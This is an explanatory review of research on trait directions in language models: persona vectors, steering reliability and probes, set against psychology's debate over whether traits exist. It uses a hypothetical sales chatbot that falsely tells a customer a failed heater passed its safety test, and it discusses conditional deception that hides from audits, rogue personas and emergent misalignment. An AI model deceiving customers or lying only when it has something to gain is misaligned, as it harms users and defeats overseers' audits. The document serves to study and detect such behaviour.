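The team tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten tasks that ranged from lists of colours to news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the weight changes for the tenth. When they removed it at the right strength, the student lost its preference for the animal and still performed the task well. To find out what the direction represented, they subtracted it several times over. The model then began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a researcher could have identified the trait without a list of candidates.

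The animal's return is odd, because subtracting the direction more than once pushes the model away from the trait. The model also named the animal when asked for its least favourite, so the direction may represent owls as a subject rather than a love of owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) makes the same point about earlier experiments, which couldn't show whether the student had acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept. The paper also identifies hidden traits without the training data, by comparing the weight changes in the student's adapter with directions for words.

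Egan and colleagues' method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so someone still has to amplify the direction and interpret the result. The method also assumes that a trait has much the same effect on every dataset. Egan and colleagues argue that an inconsistent trait is less of a threat because student models won't reliably inherit it. This argument is less reassuring for deceptiveness, because a model that deceives only when it has something to gain could strongly affect a few datasets and leave the rest unchanged. They leave traits that depend on conditions to future work.

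## What a trait direction is evidence of

Suppose a researcher has found a "deceptive" direction in a sales chatbot and measures the projection onto it in three conversations. In the first, the chatbot writes dialogue for a liar in a play. In the second, it summarises a fraud trial. In the third, it tells a customer that a heater passed its safety test, although its instructions state that the heater failed. The projection is high in all three and low when the chatbot explains how to boil an egg. Only the third conversation would worry a developer, but the projection doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

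There are at least four ways to read such a direction, and each makes its own prediction.

| Reading | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Word meaning: the direction reflects how words such as "deceive", "cheat" and "sly" are related in language | The projection is high wherever deceit is the subject |
| Character: it represents a kind of person the model can play or describe | The projection rises and falls with the character whose words or actions the model is processing |
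| Cause: it helps produce the model's behaviour | Removing the direction makes the model deceive less, and removing a random direction doesn't |
| Disposition: it marks a lasting tendency of the model | Projections in ordinary conversations predict how often the model deceives when it has a reason to |

A direction that represents liars in general could also make the Assistant lie, and if it were often active, the model would be disposed to lie. But a direction that represents liars may have no effect on what the Assistant does, and one that can make the Assistant lie may rarely be active in conversations with customers.

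### Word meaning or conduct

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Around 1980 the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed the systematic distortion hypothesis. They argued that when people rate their acquaintances from memory, the correlations among the ratings come more from the meanings of the trait words than from how the acquaintances behaved. They accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences cluster as the trait words suggest.

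*Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) summarises evidence from seven studies in which observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. The researchers also had a table of how similar the categories of behaviour were in meaning. On average, the correlations among the memory ratings correlated at 0.75 with the similarities in this table, but at only about 0.25 with the correlations in the recorded behaviour. In one of the older data sets, from a boys' summer camp, loud outbursts and how a boy spent the quiet hour correlated at −0.14 in the records and 0.88 in the later ratings.

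This complicates research on trait directions. Models learn from people's descriptions, so a "deceptive" direction may lie close to a "greedy" one just because writers use both words to describe the same villains. Geng and colleagues' human table also consists of ratings, so the hypothesis predicts that a model's table would match it even if neither table had much to do with behavior.

Romer and Revelle blame the way observers recorded behaviour, which was usually to tick the one category that best described each act. If someone watches eight acts, one from each of eight categories, every pair of categories correlates at −1/7, or −0.14, because a tick for one rules out a tick for the others. That includes "dominant" and "extraverted", which correlate at 0.71 in a standard model of trait words. The recording method is therefore part of the reason the records lack the expected correlations.

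Romer and Revelle gave eight psychology students 32 sentences about imaginary people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students picked which of eight traits best fitted each sentence. The other four rated each sentence on all eight traits. All the students then rated the imaginary people from memory.

| Correlation between tables | One trait per sentence | All eight traits rated |
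|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments and word meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Immediate judgments and memory ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Memory ratings and word meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The distortion appeared only when students had to pick one trait. This is a fair criticism of the older studies but a weak defence of traits, because the sentences already contained trait words. With no conduct to observe, the students could hardly have based their ratings on anything except meaning. The criticism also doesn't clearly apply to Shweder and D'Andrade's 1980 study of a videotaped family, in which observers could tick several categories at once. "Advise" and "suggest" still correlated at 0.00 in the records and 0.51 in memory. Romer and Revelle suspect that observers used only one of the two words at a time, but they couldn't check.

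If word meaning affects labels as soon as someone describes an act, labelling replies promptly won't prevent this. A model judge that scores one reply for 20 traits will tend to give "sly" and "deceptive" similar scores because the words mean similar things.

*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede et al., 2025) gives five reasons why judgments of two traits might correlate. Two concern the person being judged. One cause can produce both characteristics, as when a head injury causes headaches and dizziness, or one characteristic can lead to the other, as when someone who gets into fights keeps losing jobs. The other three concern how people judge. Two words can describe the same facts, a judge can like or dislike the person, and some judges agree with almost any statement.

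Shweder and D'Andrade's worry applies most closely when judgments of two traits depend on the same facts. "Punctual" and "reliable" both depend on how late someone tends to be. If judgments of punctuality follow lateness with a weight of 0.8 and judgments of reliability follow it with a weight of 0.6, the two will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, even if punctual people are no more reliable in any other way. Researchers who want to know whether deceptive models are also greedy would therefore have to count different acts for each trait, such as false statements for deception and requests for money for greed.

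Word meaning can't explain every result. Anthropic's persona vector for "evil" helped predict which training data would make a model worse, and some of that data consisted of wrong answers to maths problems, which contain nothing about evil.

### Characters and roles

The persona selection model, which compares a language model to an author, offers a different explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, a program predicts human writing better if it can infer what sort of person is writing, so a language model learns a large repertoire of characters from the text it is first trained on. Later training makes the Assistant by far the most likely character but doesn't delete the others. On this view, bad maths answers are evidence about who is writing, so training a model on them makes it more likely to play someone careless or malicious.

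If that's right, many of a model's internal directions should follow whichever character it is playing. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss two such results in *Where is the Mind?*. In their study with Gilg and Paleka, a direction that tracked how much the model liked a task was strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the same direction became strongly active for the phishing email. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for whether a claim is true could also depend on the persona. A lie detector that compares a reply with what the model "represents as true" may therefore be comparing it with the current character's beliefs.

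Another result seems to contradict this. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and the models' representations of truth stayed largely the same. They changed much more in models with emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behavior that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Beckmann and Butlin reconcile the findings by distinguishing a persona, a stable set of dispositions that recurs unprompted, from a role, a shallower performance on top of a persona. For example, an Assistant asked to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model made to adopt the character more deeply complies with them.

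A chatbot that writes a liar's lines is presumably playing a role. A chatbot that misleads a customer may also be playing a role, if its instructions ask for a pushy salesman, or it may have slipped into a dishonest persona. The distinction between a role and a persona is useful but hard to apply in advance, because there is no agreed measure of how deep a performance has to go before it counts as a persona.

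A direction can also describe the user. Beckmann and Butlin repeated a conversation from Lu and colleagues' work in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to speak as a conscious being. They capped the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing, which kept its replies close to the Assistant. While the model read the user's messages, its projections onto the axis were almost the same as without capping. During those messages, the axis apparently describes the user, whichever character the model has been playing. A monitor that averages a "deceptive" direction over a whole conversation could therefore flag an honest model because the user was lying.

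### What bears the trait

A lasting trait must belong to something that persists. A model's weights persist, but they produce both honest and dishonest characters. The trait can't belong to a particular computer either, because one chip can handle many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between data centres. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity, if any, we should count as a mind, and they note that the question arises even for people who regard talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. They think three candidates deserve serious consideration.

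**The virtual instance** is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the transcript is almost all that connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also looks up numbers it computed for earlier tokens. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier tokens. These links can carry something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the next line, and Claude wrote towards that word.

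An **instance-persona** is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. A chatbot that starts out honest and ends up as a swindler therefore counts as two instance-personas. One objection is that a change of character doesn't seem to create a new individual. People generally regard Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, as the same man before and after the accident. The swindler would also have access to everything the honest chatbot had computed, which would be unusual for a new individual.

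The **model-persona** is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a given persona wherever it appears. Suppose a user grows attached to a character, loses the account and later gets the same model to produce the character again. If the character is the model-persona, the user has found it again. But the two conversations share no memory, and the character's beliefs in one could contradict its beliefs in the other.

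Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how a persona persists within a conversation, using one in which Qwen speaks as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations for Qwen's past replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis in 16 of its layers. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a language model. On 12 other questions, a model judge's average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 with the edit, on a scale from 0 for the Assistant to 9 for the conscious being. The experiment covers only one conversation with one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through activations, and not only because the model rereads the transcript.

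The model-persona view also needs personas to be distinct, so that a model settles into one and is hard to move out of it. Beckmann and Butlin cite some evidence for this. Training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports led to similar misaligned directions, and models that turned malicious during a conversation were hard to bring back. But Lu and colleagues found that a few ordinary questions brought Qwen back towards the Assistant, which looks more like gradual variation than a set of distinct personas.

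The choice between these views affects how an auditor should test for deceptiveness. Suppose the Assistant persona appears in 99% of conversations and lies in 0.1% of them, while a rogue persona appears in the other 1% and lies in half of those. The model then lies in about 0.6% of all conversations, and the rogue persona accounts for five-sixths of the lies. An auditor who tests only the Assistant will find a rate of 0.1%. To find the rest, the auditor would have to measure how each persona behaves and how often it appears in ordinary use.

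### Internal readouts move more easily than answers

Researchers can test the causal reading directly, by changing a model's internal activity and watching what it does. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared the effect of such changes on an internal measurement and on the model's answers. They used the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name the trait that each statement concerns. Their procedure had four steps:

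1. They trained a linear probe to read the trait from the activations at each layer.
2. They ranked neurons by how well each one's activity separated the statements about one trait from all the others.
3. They took the top 30% of neurons for a target trait and set them to very high values, equal to the 99th percentile of their activity on statements about that trait. They set the neurons for the correct trait to very low values.
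4. They counted how often the probe, or the model's own answer, switched to the target trait.

When the researchers changed neurons at layer 16, the probe's output switched to some target traits more than 80% of the time and seldom to a trait other than the target. The model's answers were harder to change. Even when the researchers changed neurons throughout the network, the answers switched to the most successful target only about half the time, and attempts to produce "agreeableness" often produced "extraversion" instead. When they changed only layer 16, the answers hardly ever switched to the target.

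Changing the neurons can switch the probe's output without changing the model's answer, partly because the probe reads the same layer that the researchers changed. They also chose those neurons for separating the same 60 statements. The model's answer depends on later layers too, which can still use the statement in the prompt. Suppose the probe outputs "extraversion" whenever a certain number is above 2, while the model gives that answer only if this number plus a contribution from later layers exceeds 6. Raising the number from 1 to 3 switches the probe's output, but if the later layers contribute 1, the total is only 4 and the model's answer stays the same.

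Neither measurement involves behaviour in the ordinary sense. Recognising that "I am the life of the party" is about extraversion is a vocabulary task, so these neurons are best interpreted as representing word meaning. They don't mirror the structure of human personality either. Agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to correlate in people, but their neurons overlapped relatively little. The selection method may have contributed, because it favours neurons that respond to only one trait.

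In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) came closer to testing behaviour. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character five trait scores and a description in its own words. They then gave the model each description, asked it ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. They used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. The directions cleanly separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait.

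To test steering, the researchers had the model choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the best direction, increasing the steering strength moved its choices steadily from introverted to extraverted. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering either way had no visible effect. The researchers saw little change in open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision, though they judged these only by reading them.

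They also tried a label-free alternative, the direction of greatest variation in the activations. It was nearly perpendicular to the regression directions and didn't reliably steer the model. As in the earlier example of length and warmth, the largest source of variation was not the trait of interest.

One possible reason for the weak effect on open-ended answers is that Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, whereas the persona-vector pipeline adds it at every token of the reply. Adding it once may be enough to change which statement the model chooses, but not enough to affect several paragraphs. They couldn't steer more strongly because that turned the text into gibberish.

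The layer where a trait is easiest to detect may be the wrong place to change it. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three models statements such as "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" and found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. Harada and Hamada's probes could detect the Big Five traits about a fifth of the way through. These findings are compatible because a probe can detect a difference in early layers that becomes large only in later ones. But according to the studies that Beckmann and Butlin cite, steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. Frising and Balcells found no consistent difference between layers, so the best place to steer may depend on the model and the method.

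### Why steering fails on some prompts

An average effect can hide many failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones. For each set, Braun averaged the differences in activations between the two answers to 250 questions. Braun then used this average to steer Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on 500 new questions and measured how far its preference between the two answers shifted.

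Steering worked on average, but on about a third of the questions it pushed the model the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour, so steering a model away from a bad habit could make the habit more likely on up to half the questions.

Steering worked better when the differences for individual questions pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. Suppose two questions give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the average describes neither question well. Steering also worked better when the two kinds of answers were well separated along the average direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single straight line represents the behaviour well.

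Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples. Instructions made the individual differences agree much more closely, but no type of prompt steered the model clearly better than the others. High agreement may therefore just mean that all the prompts contained the same instruction. The directions from different types of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, though they worked about equally well overall. A direction that increases deception is therefore one way to increase it, and there may be others at nearly right angles to it. Removing that direction might leave much of the deception in place.

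### From a cause to a disposition

Even reliable steering would not show whether the fourth reading is correct, because evidence for a disposition has to come from how a model behaves without steering.

Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether people have such dispositions. As Romer and Revelle describe it, Walter Mischel and others argued that behaviour depends too much on the situation for stable traits to explain it. Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 that stability does appear if researchers observe enough behaviour. For example, if behaviour in any two situations correlates at only 0.1, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives the average over 30 situations a reliability of (30 × 0.1) / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 0.77. Similarly, a single reply or projection is weak evidence of a model's character.

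Averaging doesn't work as well for traits that depend on incentives. Suppose one model never lies in 90 conversations that give it no reason to, but lies in 5 of 10 that do. Another lies in 5% of each kind. Both lie in 5% of conversations overall, but the first has learned to lie only when it has a reason to. Researchers would have to report its rates for the two kinds of conversation separately to describe its disposition.

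There is still little evidence that directions measure dispositions. Geng and colleagues' directions captured a fictional character's way of talking better than its personality, and models' descriptions of themselves barely predict their behaviour. The persona vectors were better predictors, but they predicted how training would change a model. The researchers didn't check how well a model's projections forecast its behaviour under temptation.

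### Measurements that would separate the readings

The sales chatbot's "deceptive" direction was active for the liar's lines, the fraud trial and the misled customer. Researchers could test the word-meaning reading by having the chatbot write the same reply, "The heater passed its safety test", under three sets of instructions. In the first, the heater passed. In the second, it failed. In the third, it passed but a different product failed, so the instructions mention a failure and the reply is still true. If the projection is high in both the second and third cases, the direction is responding to talk of failed tests. If it is high only in the second, neither the words of the reply nor the mention of a failure can explain it. The same check on the trial would compare an accurate summary with one that clears a guilty defendant. If both score equally high, the direction is responding to the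 subject of the trial.

The researchers could use the play to test the character reading. They could ask for a scene in which a swindler and an honest accountant discuss the same missing money, and measure each line separately. The score along a direction for deceitful characters should rise on the swindler's lines and fall on the accountant's, though both talk about fraud. In the customer's conversation, they should measure only the chatbot's tokens, so that a dishonest customer doesn't raise the score. They could also check whether the chatbot still represents the heater as unsafe. If it does, it may be the Assistant playing a salesman. If its representation of the facts has changed too, the chatbot may have taken on a persona that believes the sales pitch, and it would be harder to justify calling its reply a lie.

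To test the causal reading, the researchers would subtract the direction in all three conversations, and subtract random directions of the same length for comparison. If the swindler becomes honest and the summary plays down the fraud, but the model still tells the customer that the heater is safe, the direction controls how the model portrays deceit but not whether it deceives. If the model now tells the customer the truth and the play is still convincing, the direction affects the Assistant's own conduct. Given Braun's results, they would need to repeat this with many products and report how often the subtraction has the opposite effect, as well as the average effect.

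Testing for a disposition takes the most work, because the researchers can't steer the model or ask it to lie. They would write several hundred conversations in which they know the facts, and give the chatbot something to gain from lying in half of them. The projections from the other half should predict how often it lies when it could gain by lying. A single model provides only one comparison, so they would need many models, for example from different stages of training or different developers. They would also have to vary the setting. If the lies stop when the same model works for a hospital instead of a heater company, the tendency may come from the salesman persona or the company's instructions, in which case a developer could remove it without retraining.
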